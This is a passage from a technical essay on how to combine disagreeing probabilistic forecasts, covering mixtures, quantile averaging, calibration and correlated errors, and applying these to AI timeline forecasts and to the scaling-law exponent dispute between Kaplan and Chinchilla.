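Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between a mixture and quantile averaging should depend on a hypothesis about why the forecasts differ. A mixture is appropriate if each forecast describes a possible future that the others leave out, while quantile averaging is appropriate if each is a noisy version of the same underlying distribution, with roughly the right width but a slightly wrong position.

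They tested this on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models used different average transmission rates (1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8), each with some uncertainty around its rate. They then varied the models' assumptions about immunity. In the first case, immunity lasted in all four models. In the second, it lasted in two and faded in two. In the third, every model gave both possibilities equal probability. They ran each model 100,000 times to produce distributions of total cases over a year and cases in the worst week. They then used the CRPS to score the combined forecasts on 1,000 simulated outcomes from each of ten possible futures.

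Quantile averaging and the mixture gave similar forecasts of total cases when all the models treated immunity in the same way. When the models were split on immunity, the mixture scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes. An epidemic either died out after 500 to 1,000 cases or became permanent, with 1,500 to 2,000 cases. Quantile averaging put its second peak between these two ranges, at 1,000 to 1,500 cases.

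Immunity had little effect on the worst week, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better in 54% of outcomes overall, and in 71% when the true rate was the average of the four models' rates, the situation its defenders have in mind. These percentages depend on the futures the team chose to simulate. In every one, the true rate was either the rate one model assumed or the average of all four, so the test did not cover futures that all the models had missed.

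The team also added a fifth model with a transmission rate of 2.4, above any rate in the simulated futures. This made the mixture much wider but hardly changed the width of the quantile average. Exterior trimming, which leaves out the highest and lowest probabilities at each value, improved the mixture's forecast of the worst week in 69% of outcomes. But trimming could discard the only study that accounts for something important.

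A set of AI forecasts may contain both kinds of disagreement. Suppose two teams assume that training compute keeps growing and centre their forecasts on 2029 and 2031, while two others assume that growth stalls and centre theirs on 2039 and 2041. Howerton and colleagues point out that forecasts grouped like this may need one method within each group and another across groups. If all four standard deviations are 3 years, quantile averaging within each group gives the two forecasts in the example above, centred on 2030 and 2040. A mixture of these two would keep the disagreement about whether growth stalls.

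### Why a mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) prove in *Combining predictive distributions* that any mixture of different calibrated forecasts is overdispersed, meaning its intervals are too wide.

The proof uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability a forecast gave to a result no higher than the actual one. If a forecast centred on 2030 has a standard deviation of 3 years and the event happens in 2033, its PIT is 0.84. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. PITs bunch around 0.5 if the forecasts are too wide, and near 0 and 1 if they are too narrow.

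A mixture's PIT is the weighted average of the individual PITs, $Z_i$. Averaging quantities that do not move in perfect step reduces their variance, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_iZ_i\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\operatorname{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)<\frac{1}{12}$$

The mixture's PITs are therefore too close to 0.5. In the two-forecast example, a date of 2035 is in the tail of both studies' forecasts, with a PIT of 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second, but it is the median of the mixture, with a PIT of 0.5.

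Gneiting and Ranjan show how large the effect can be by simulating three forecasters, each of whom knows one public fact and one private fact and states the correct distribution given those facts. The variance of each forecaster's PITs was between 0.081 and 0.086, close to the ideal 0.083, but the mixture's was 0.066, which means its intervals were wider than necessary. The mixture still had a better average score than any individual forecaster because it drew on all their private information.

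Their remedy is to correct the mixture using past forecasts and outcomes. The simpler version, the spread-adjusted pool, multiplies the width of each forecast by a constant before mixing. The more flexible version, the beta-transformed pool, changes the mixture's cumulative probabilities through the cumulative distribution function $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ of a beta distribution:

$$G(x)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_iF_i(x)\Big)$$

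If α and β are both 1, nothing changes. If both are 1.5, a probability of 5% becomes about 2% and a probability of 25% becomes about 20%, which moves probability away from the tails.

They applied both corrections to two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, which came from eight runs of one regional weather model with different starting and boundary conditions. They estimated the corrections on 500 days and tested them on another 559. The corrections raised the mixture's PIT variance from 0.057 to 0.070 and 0.072, made the forecasts narrower, and improved their scores. The spread-adjusted pool used a constant of 0.77. For the two AI forecasts, the same constant would reduce the mixture's standard deviation only from 5.8 to 5.5 years, because nearly all of that spread comes from the distance between the studies.

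### Disagreement makes the average more accurate

Knüppel and Krüger make the case against the disagreement term with a short calculation. If $Y$ is the outcome, $M_i$ are the mean forecasts of $n$ equally weighted studies and $\bar M$ is their average, then

$$\frac1n\sum_i(Y-M_i)^2=(Y-\bar M)^2+D$$

where D is the disagreement, the variance of the mean forecasts. The average squared error of the individual studies equals the squared error of their average plus D. So for a given level of individual error, more disagreement means a more accurate average. The studies' errors partly cancel.

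If each study states its own error variance correctly on average, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is the average stated variance minus the expected disagreement. The mixture's variance is the average stated variance plus the disagreement, so on average it is too large by twice the expected disagreement. For example, two studies with independent errors and correct standard deviations of 3 years would have an expected disagreement, D, of 4.5. The average of their forecasts would have an error variance of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, or a standard deviation of 2.1 years. The mixture would have a typical variance of 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, or a standard deviation of 3.7 years.

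Knüppel and Krüger propose a centred linear pool, which shifts all the distributions to the same mean before mixing them. This removes D. For normal forecasts with equal standard deviations, it gives the same result as quantile averaging, which in this example is a standard deviation of 3 years. That is still too wide, but the excess variance is half as large.

Disagreement could still be useful if it were higher before large errors. Knüppel and Krüger show that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the combined forecast if the forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased and the weights minimise the expected squared error. These conditions are strict, and with poorly chosen weights disagreement can predict errors, because a large gap between the forecasts then means that the combined forecast is far from the better one.

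### How overconfident the studies would have to be

All these results against the mixture assume that the individual forecasts have about the right width. Knüppel and Krüger accept that the mixture's extra variance can help if those forecasts are too narrow. Their equation implies that the mixture has the right variance on average if the studies understate their error variance by 2D, and that the centred pool does if they understate it by D. Both are too wide if the studies don't understate it at all, and too narrow if they understate it by more than 2D.

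In the two-forecast example, D is 25 and each study's stated variance is 9. If a gap of this size is typical, the centred pool would have the right spread if the actual standard deviation of the studies' errors were about 5.8 years, and the mixture would if it were about 7.7 years. Both figures are well above the 3 years that the teams state.

This ten-year gap is also hard to explain if the stated widths are right. Whatever the correct date, the two studies' average squared error will be at least 25, compared with the 9 expected from unbiased forecasts with standard deviations of 3 years. If those standard deviations were correct and the errors independent, unbiased forecasts would be ten or more years apart only about once in 54 cases. Even if one study's error were always the exact opposite of the other's, it would happen only about once in ten. So when intervals barely overlap, the disagreement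 is evidence that at least one team is overconfident or that the teams are forecasting different events. The mixture is a better default in that situation, although adding D is a crude way to correct intervals that are too narrow.

We learn much less from a smaller gap. If the studies' forecasts had been centered on 2033 and 2037, D would be 4 and the mixture's standard deviation would be 3.6 years, compared with 3 years for quantile averaging. A four-year gap is about what we would expect from two calibrated studies with independent errors.

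### Tests on inflation, shares and financial losses

Knüppel and Krüger tested the centred pool on US inflation from 1976 to 2018. They combined a model based on a survey of professional forecasters with a purely statistical one, at horizons of one to five quarters. The ordinary mixture did slightly better at one quarter, but the difference was not statistically significant. From two to five quarters, the centred pool did significantly better on both scoring rules, with one exception. The improvements were small. Both models' stated variances were also larger than their squared errors to begin with, so any method that removed some of the spread had an advantage in this test.

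Their 2019 working paper used a different pair of inflation models, whose average stated variance was about 50% too large. Disagreement had a correlation of only about 0.1 with squared errors, while the average stated variance had one of almost 0.4. The same paper also combined 15 models of monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2015. The models made nearly identical mean forecasts, so disagreement was only about 0.06, compared with an average stated variance of 23, and the two pools performed equally well. The choice of method hardly matters when within-study uncertainty is so much larger than disagreement.

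*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging also did better than the mixture when the individual forecasts had large biases. For this to work, the biases have to cancel at least partly, because quantile averaging cannot correct an error that is in the same direction in every forecast.

*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) tested the mixture and other ways of combining 90 methods for forecasting the size of rare financial losses on six indices. The mixture was one of only three combination methods that passed all four calibration tests on every index. It forecast more extreme losses than a simple average of the individual forecasts did, and another method that leaned towards the extreme forecasts also did well. This pattern would be expected if many of the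 individual methods understated the risk.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes the results across applications as mixed and treats the choice between the mixture and quantile averaging as an empirical question. The mixture averages the cumulative curves vertically, and quantile averaging does so horizontally. The paper proposes averaging them at an angle in between, but the best angle would also have to be chosen using evidence about past forecasts.

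More recent theory also leaves the question open. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends the earlier results to a family of scoring rules that includes the CRPS. A mixture always scores better than its members do on average, by exactly the amount they disagree, and it is also the distribution closest to them on average. However, a mixture of calibrated forecasts is still too wide. Quantile averaging can be better calibrated, but both methods fail a stricter test, which requires outcomes to follow a given distribution across all the occasions when it is the forecast. The mixture is therefore a reasonable way to represent the collective view of a group of studies, even when that view would make a poorly calibrated forecast.

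### What past outcomes can correct

Forecasters with a long enough record can calculate the PITs of earlier combined forecasts, see whether these bunch in the middle or at the ends, and adjust the next forecast accordingly, instead of choosing between the two methods on principle. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) lets this correction change over time, because a mixture that was too wide in one period may be too narrow in another. It also replaces the beta correction with a more flexible curve, which can handle forecasts with several peaks. On nine exchange rates and US inflation, the method generally made the PITs more even, and it improved accuracy most clearly when the original forecasts were badly calibrated. The paper also shows that a poorly fitting correction can make a forecast worse.

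The record has to include the full distributions that forecasters issued and the outcomes. If a study's errors are normally distributed and their true standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, about 18 independent outcomes are needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. If it is twice the stated one, seven are enough. Estimating a correction can take more data than detecting the problem. Even with 170 quarters of inflation data, Knüppel and Krüger found that the spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools seldom did significantly better than their centred pool, which needs no estimated correction.

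Forecasts of when AI will reach human-level ability have no track record yet. Teams can check their shorter-term forecasts, such as those of next year's training compute or benchmark scores, which would at least reveal a habit of overconfidence. But a team whose one-year intervals have the right width may still be far too confident about the next ten years. Forecasts that come due in the same year also often miss for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

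When forecasts have no track record, Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on the likely source of the disagreement, and checking whether other methods would lead to a different decision. Planners can also look at the forecasts separately or show only their outer limits. For the two AI studies, the limits on the chance of reaching the threshold by 2030 are practically zero and 50%. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) tested both displays by showing people several temperature forecasts and asking whether they would pay for blankets to protect alpacas from frost. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people gave more weight to the worst case with either display. When people saw all the forecasts and most were close together, they mainly followed the cluster and tended to discount the outlier. Following the cluster would be a mistake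 if those forecasts came from teams using the same data and assumptions.

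## Errors the studies have in common

Teams that use the same data and assumptions can make the same mistake, so their forecasts can be similar and still wrong. A shared error moves every study in the same direction, so it does not show up as disagreement. It can also be missing from each study's own interval, because teams usually calculate their intervals as if the data and assumptions were right. Adding the spread within the studies to the spread between them could therefore still give a range that is too narrow.

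### Disagreement and common shocks

Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split each forecaster's error into a common part and an individual part:

$$e_i=\lambda+\varepsilon_i$$

The common part, λ, is the effect of events between the forecast and the target date that nobody foresaw. The individual part, $\varepsilon_i$, comes from the forecaster's own model, judgement or reading of the data. Only the individual part separates the forecasts from each other. If the two parts are independent, then

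$$U=D+\sigma_\lambda^2$$

Here U is the variance of a typical forecaster's error, D is the disagreement between forecasters, and $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is the variance of the common shocks still to come.

Suppose several teams forecast when training compute will reach some level. A chip shortage or a financial crisis would delay that date and shift all their errors in the same direction. Say the teams' forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 years, and common shocks independently move the date with a standard deviation of 4 years. The forecasts' errors then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 years, and disagreement between the teams makes up only a fifth of the variance.

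Lahiri and Sheng conclude that how reliably disagreement measures uncertainty depends on how stable the forecasting environment is and how far ahead the forecast looks. Common shocks accumulate. If they add a variance of 1 each year and disagreement stays at 1, disagreement is half of the total variance one year ahead but only 9% ten years ahead. Many forecasts of human-level AI look at least a decade ahead, where disagreement is likely to understate uncertainty the most.

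Averaging cannot remove the common part of the error, just as it could not remove the public error in Wallis's model. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) show in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* that the error variance of an average of n forecasts approaches $\sigma_\lambda^2$ as n grows. In the example, averaging the forecasts of eight teams would leave an error of about 4.1 years, and averaging those of a thousand teams would still leave 4.0.

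They nevertheless argue that policymakers should add disagreement back in and treat a combined forecast as being as uncertain as a randomly chosen individual forecast. Knüppel and Krüger start from the same equation but want to leave disagreement out, which seems right for a planner who uses the average, because the theorem implies that the individual errors mostly cancel. The broader measure makes more sense for someone who will follow a single study without knowing which is best, though neither choice removes $\sigma_\lambda^2$.

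Economists can estimate $\sigma_\lambda^2$ from the past errors of the average forecast. Lahiri and colleagues also assume that the common shocks average out to zero and that forecasters' biases fade over time. These assumptions are harder to defend for AI. If every team uses a database that underestimates the compute of the largest models, their errors could have the same sign year after year, and there is no track record yet that would show this.

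### What surveys of economists show

A few surveys of professional forecasters ask for probabilities as well as a single best guess, so economists can check whether disagreement rises and falls with uncertainty. Rich and Tracy did this in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2018), using the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2017. Each quarter, a little over 40 forecasters gave one-year forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. For each forecaster, Rich and Tracy measured the average distance between that forecaster's point forecast and everyone else's, and the width of the middle half of the forecaster's own probability distribution.

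For growth and inflation, forecasters who disagreed more with the others also tended to report more uncertainty. But disagreement explained very little of the variation in uncertainty, and the link disappeared after Rich and Tracy allowed for lasting differences between forecasters and changes over time. The results were similar before and after the financial crisis. The link was more robust, though still weak, when Rich and Tracy compared whole distributions instead of point forecasts. The extra information came mainly from cases where the point forecasts were close together but the distributions had different shapes. A reader who compares only the medians of AI studies would miss such differences.

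A likely reason for the weak link is that uncertainty varied mostly between forecasters, while disagreement varied mostly over time. Disagreement jumped during the financial crisis. Some forecasters regularly reported wide distributions and others narrow ones. If AI teams have similar habits, the width of a study's interval may reflect those habits more than the difficulty of the question.

Some studies do find that disagreement rises with uncertainty. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, describe the results from the US survey as mixed. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest positive link in 1987, and Giordani and Söderlind found a stronger one in 2003, although critics object to their use of normal distributions for answers that put probability in only two intervals. In the Bank of England's survey, Boero, Smith and Wallis found a strong positive correlation when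 they included the financial crisis, mainly because of what happened at its start. So a large jump in disagreement probably does indicate greater uncertainty, but small changes reveal little about it.

*Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of US monetary policy discussions, also supports a limited use of disagreement. Between 1994 and early 2025, public measures of uncertainty were higher in quarters when growth projections were more dispersed. But the dispersion did not indicate whether the consensus would be too high or too low, which is a serious limitation for planners worried about shared error.

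Disagreement sometimes falls as uncertainty rises. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between the two in a survey of US consumers. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes one possible cause, which it calls the stale-consensus effect. As everyone's information gets older, forecasters rely more on the same long-run average, so their forecasts converge while each forecaster becomes less certain. Suppose one forecaster expects a growth rate to be 2 points above its long-run average, another expects 4, and both expect half of the remaining gap to close every year. Their forecasts differ by 1 point for the following year and by half a point for the year after that.

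Forecasters may also stay close to the consensus to protect their reputations. *Uncertainty and macroeconomic forecasts* (2024) finds that forecasters in Bloomberg's survey disagree more and are less accurate when macroeconomic uncertainty is high, but disagree less and are more accurate when financial uncertainty is high. The paper suggests that financial uncertainty encourages forecasters to stick to the consensus to avoid large errors. If so, their agreement partly reflects caution, and their forecasts are not independent.

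These studies mostly compare disagreement with the uncertainty that forecasters report, but actual errors matter more to planners. In an earlier paper, *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (2017), Rich and Tracy found that forecasters who disagreed more with the others were less accurate, and that disagreement predicted accuracy better than reported uncertainty did. This supports using disagreement, at least to identify weaker forecasts. However, most of the variation in accuracy was between survey dates, because some periods were hard for everyone, as would happen with a large common shock.

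Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps show whether agreement reflects skill. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a group of AI advisors forecast price changes. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and 21.1 in the quarter where they disagreed most. A forecast of no change had errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points in the same cases. The advisors agreed more when prices were going to move less, and they were no better than the baseline when they agreed. The amount of disagreement still helped to predict the size of the error, which is useful to a planner, but agreement was not evidence of skill.

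### Eight studies worth about one and a half

A correlation can express how much of their error the studies share. Suppose each of n studies has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

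The visible spread depends only on the differences between studies, and the shared part of the error cancels when one study is subtracted from another. The expected sample variance is half the expected squared difference between two studies:

$$\operatorname{E}[s^2]=\tfrac12\operatorname{E}[(e_i-e_j)^2]=\tfrac12(2\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2)=\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

So a higher correlation makes the average less accurate and also makes the studies agree more. Dividing the variance of one study by the variance of the average gives the effective number of independent studies:

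$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The table shows results for eight studies with σ = 1. The third column is the square root of the expected sample variance, and the fourth is the standard error a reader would calculate from it by assuming independence.

| Correlation ρ | Actual standard deviation of the average's error | Visible spread | Standard error assuming independence | Effective number of studies |
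|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.6, eight studies give about as much information as one and a half independent ones. If each study's error has a standard deviation, σ, of 5 years, the average's error has a standard deviation of 4.0 years, but the standard deviation across the studies' central estimates is only about 3.2 years. A reader who assumes independence would use that spread to calculate a standard error of 1.1 years and a 95% interval of about ±2.6 years, whereas the correct interval is about ±7.9 years.

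More studies of the same kind would barely improve the average. Doubling their number from 8 to 16 would reduce the standard deviation of the average's error from 0.81 to 0.79, and adding more could never reduce it below √0.6, or 0.77. Adding one study that was just as noisy but had an independent error would reduce it to 0.63 if that study received 39% of the weight, but only to 0.73 if all nine were weighted equally. A study with separate data and methods can therefore warrant several times the weight of any other, even if its result looks like an outlier.

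An analyst cannot estimate the correlation ρ from one set of forecasts of the same event. Adding two years to every central estimate would not change the differences between the studies, so Cochran's Q and the between-study variance τ² would stay the same. The analyst has to estimate ρ from past outcomes or judge it from how much data and method the studies share. The indistinguishable interpretation of climate ensembles, for example, implies a correlation of 0.5.

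### When both spreads together are too narrow

Shared error can make the total of the two spreads too small, depending on what the studies' own intervals cover. If each study states its full error variance correctly, the total is instead too large for the average forecast, which was Knüppel and Krüger's objection to the mixture.

Suppose instead that eight studies have a correlation of 0.6 and σ = 1, but each leaves out the shared error and reports a variance of only 0.4. Adding the expected disagreement of 0.35 gives a total of 0.75. This is still slightly more than the average's error variance of 0.65, because the total counts the individual errors twice while averaging removes most of them. With a correlation of 0.8, however, the studies would report a variance of 0.2 and the total would be about 0.38, below the average's error variance of 0.83. The total is too small when the correlation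 exceeds about 0.64 for the average of eight studies, or about 0.47 for a planner who relies on one study picked at random.

The two spreads together therefore understate uncertainty only if the studies' intervals leave out much of the shared error and the correlation is fairly high. A careful team can allow for future shocks, such as a chip shortage, in its interval, but it is harder to allow for a mistake in a standard database or an assumption that the whole field takes for granted.

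Economic forecasts suggest that long-range intervals tend to be too narrow. Clements and colleagues cite work on the US survey in which forecasters overstated their uncertainty in forecasts up to a year ahead but understated it for the following year. The inflation forecasts of four central banks showed a similar pattern. AI forecasts extend much further ahead, but these findings do not show how much of any missing uncertainty comes from shared error.

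### Many teams with the same data

Many-analyst experiments measure how much results vary when different teams analyze the same data. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams the same record of trades in European share-index futures and asked them to test the same six hypotheses. The teams' results differed substantially because they made different choices about how to measure and model the data. The paper calls this variation non-standard error. It was about as large as the ordinary standard errors, it fell after rounds of feedback, and the teams underestimated it.

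Sampling error played no part in this disagreement, because every team had the same record of trades, whether or not it was representative. Suppose the sampling error and the variation from the teams' choices each have a standard deviation of 1, and the choices are independent and unbiased. One team's error then has a variance of 2, half of it shared, so ρ is 0.5. By the formula above, the average of 164 teams is about as accurate as the average of two independent studies. Its standard error is about 1.0, but a reader who took the teams' disagreement as the only source of error would calculate 0.08. The average would be even less accurate if most teams had learned the same misleading convention.

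Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of these players' odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for players with lighter skin, and 20 teams found a statistically significant increase. All 29 teams used the same skin-tone ratings, which two people had made from photographs. If those ratings were biased, every estimate could have been biased too, and the range of results would not have revealed it.

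Different analyses of the same dataset are useful because they show how much a result depends on choices that a single paper might not mention. But for AI forecasts, they measure a different part of the uncertainty than the part new data would reduce.

### How independent the evidence on AI is

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how much independent public evidence AI forecasters have. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones, but found that he could not link resources to capabilities without strong extra assumptions. His audit covers 62 AI systems and ends on 12 August 2026. The paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly for the abandoned forecast. He describes them as an audit sample, not a census, so his percentages may not apply to the whole field.

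A study that links training compute to time horizons needs both numbers for the same system. Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample have both, while 36 have only a compute estimate and 19 have only a time horizon from METR. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, have compute estimates, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026.

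Two teams that fit a curve from compute to time horizon using public data would therefore mostly be fitting the same few points, and they would share any error caused by the gaps. For example, if companies are less likely to disclose compute when they train in a new way, the missing systems would differ from the seven in a way neither team could detect. The lack of recent figures could also lead to a stale consensus, since forecasters may all fall back on the same older trend.

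Even the compute figures come largely from one source, the research organisation Epoch AI. Costa took them from Epoch and from Our World in Data, which publishes a processed version of Epoch's data, and added some from release reports. If one forecast cited Epoch and another cited Our World in Data, a reader could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

Costa also counted where 71 quantitative results in his record came from. METR's current time-horizon programme supplied 52 of them, or 73%. To summarise this concentration, he used the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each source's share:

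$$H=\sum_j p_j^2=0.542,\qquad \frac1H=1.85$$

The results come from 16 named sources, but they are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented ones. METR's share alone contributes 0.536 to the concentration index.

This figure is based on how many results each source contributed, not on how closely the results' errors are related, so it differs from the effective number of studies in the correlation formula. Results from one programme can have partly independent errors, and results from separate programmes can share the same error. The figure is also sensitive to which results Costa included. Adding 52 results from a second programme would have raised the equivalent number of sources from 1.85 to about 2.8. The audit is better evidence that Costa had few sources to choose from for this particular task than that all AI forecasts rest on fewer than two.

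Costa's concern is that the 52 measurements come from one set of tasks and one scoring process, so they are not 52 replications. A bias in the tasks would affect all of them, and forecasters have too few overlapping measurements from other programmes to estimate it. Reanalysing METR's data can show the effect of modelling choices, but it still relies on the same tasks. Costa does not present the concentration as a criticism of METR, whose published notes on its limitations and changes made the audit possible.

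The choice of tasks can change the estimated growth rate, as a revision of METR's own tasks shows. Costa compared seven systems that METR had tested on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon suite. When new time horizons are plotted against old ones on logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. He estimated a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, or every 5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval.

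Every team that used the old version would have had the same slower growth in its data, however carefully it calculated its interval. This comparison doesn't show which version is closer to the truth, and it covers only seven systems. The interval for the slope only just excludes 1. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.13 to 1.28, so no single system explains the result. His method also treats the old scores as exact, although they have errors too.

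### What independent measurement would require

A second independent programme would need its own tasks, its own timings of skilled humans, and its own scoring and software for running the models. It would also need to test many of the same systems as METR, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the systems or the tests. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take an "anchor panel" of 23 to 31 systems tested with both instruments, if the noise and the range of scores stayed about the same. The panel should include weak and strong systems from different developers, and a wider range of scores could reduce the number needed.

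Two programmes could still share errors. For example, if both used only tasks that a computer can score, they might both overestimate how well models handle work with less clearly defined goals. Some measurements should therefore be of a different kind, such as the workplace field experiments in Costa's proposed portfolio.

The easiest gap to close may be the shortage of systems with both a compute figure and a measured time horizon. If METR or another group measured the time horizons of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample, the number of systems with both figures would rise from seven to 42. Several groups could run the same models and check each other's results. But compute and time horizon might not be related in the same way for open-weight systems as for closed ones, so forecasters would still need better compute figures for closed systems. Companies could publish ranges if they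 did not want to disclose exact numbers. A separate group could also estimate compute from different evidence, such as the number of chips and the length of a training run, instead of relying on Epoch's figures.

Forecasters also need a way to estimate the correlation between their errors. The short-term forecasts that can reveal a team's overconfidence would also serve here, if several teams forecast the same results. If the forecasts are unbiased, the formulas above give a simple estimate:

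$$\hat\rho=1-\frac{\text{average sample variance of the forecasts}}{\text{average squared error of the individual forecasts}}$$

If the average sample variance is 0.4 and the average squared error is 1, the estimate is 0.6. The forecasts would have to cover many separate periods, because forecasts for the same year often have correlated errors.

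## Why studies of compute and performance reach different answers

Most disagreements between AI forecasts cannot be checked by experiment, but researchers have found the causes of one dispute about scaling laws. The studies disagreed about how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data, and their answers differed by many times more than sampling error could explain.

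A model's size is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable values that training sets. The amount of training data, D, is a count of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so on a fixed compute budget C a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Researchers train many models, find the size with the lowest loss (the error in predicting the next token) at each budget, and fit power laws to the results:

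$$N^*\propto C^{a},\qquad D^*\propto C^{1-a}$$

If a is 0.5, the best model size and the best amount of data grow at the same rate. If a is higher, most of any extra compute should go into a larger model.

### An exponent of 0.73 or 0.50

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the exponent at 0.73. They trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their summary of the result gives no interval. They advised training very large models on relatively little data.

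Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent in three ways. They took the lowest point reached by any training curve at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave 0.49. Finally, they fitted a formula to the final loss of every run:

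$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. This method gave 0.46. For the training-curve method, refitting to 100 random subsets of the data gave estimates whose middle 80% ran from 0.488 to 0.502.

The gap between 0.73 and 0.50 is about 16 times the width of that interval. With a thousand times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times larger, while 0.50 implies one about 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, which supported the lower exponent but did not explain why the earlier study had found 0.73.

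### One change at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) started from Kaplan's settings and corrected them in stages. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs. The table gives the exponent at each stage, with its 95% interval.

| Stage | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
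|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) |

The exponent starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88. They reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each parameter update.

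The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their count of operations. In Porian's set of models, leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore look smaller and less compute-intensive than they are, and the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

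The learning rate controls how much each update changes a model's parameters. Training usually begins with a low rate and raises it over a warmup period. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which is more than the small models should have trained on in total. At low budgets, a model had to train on extra tokens to get past the warmup, which left less compute for increasing model size. Larger budgets didn't have this problem, so the best model size rose steeply as the budget grew.

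Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning rate decay. After the warmup, Kaplan's learning rate fell so slowly that short runs ended before it had changed much. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. With Kaplan's large batches, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size brought the exponent to 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so decay was not needed to reach that value.

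If the decay stage is left out, counting the last layer lowered the exponent on RefinedWeb by 0.13, shortening the warmup lowered it by 0.10, and tuning lowered it by 0.11. These amounts might have differed if the team had made the corrections in another order. Each change is much larger than the interval at any stage, which is about 0.03 wide or less, so no single interval would have shown that the exponent could move this much.

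### The same curve in different units

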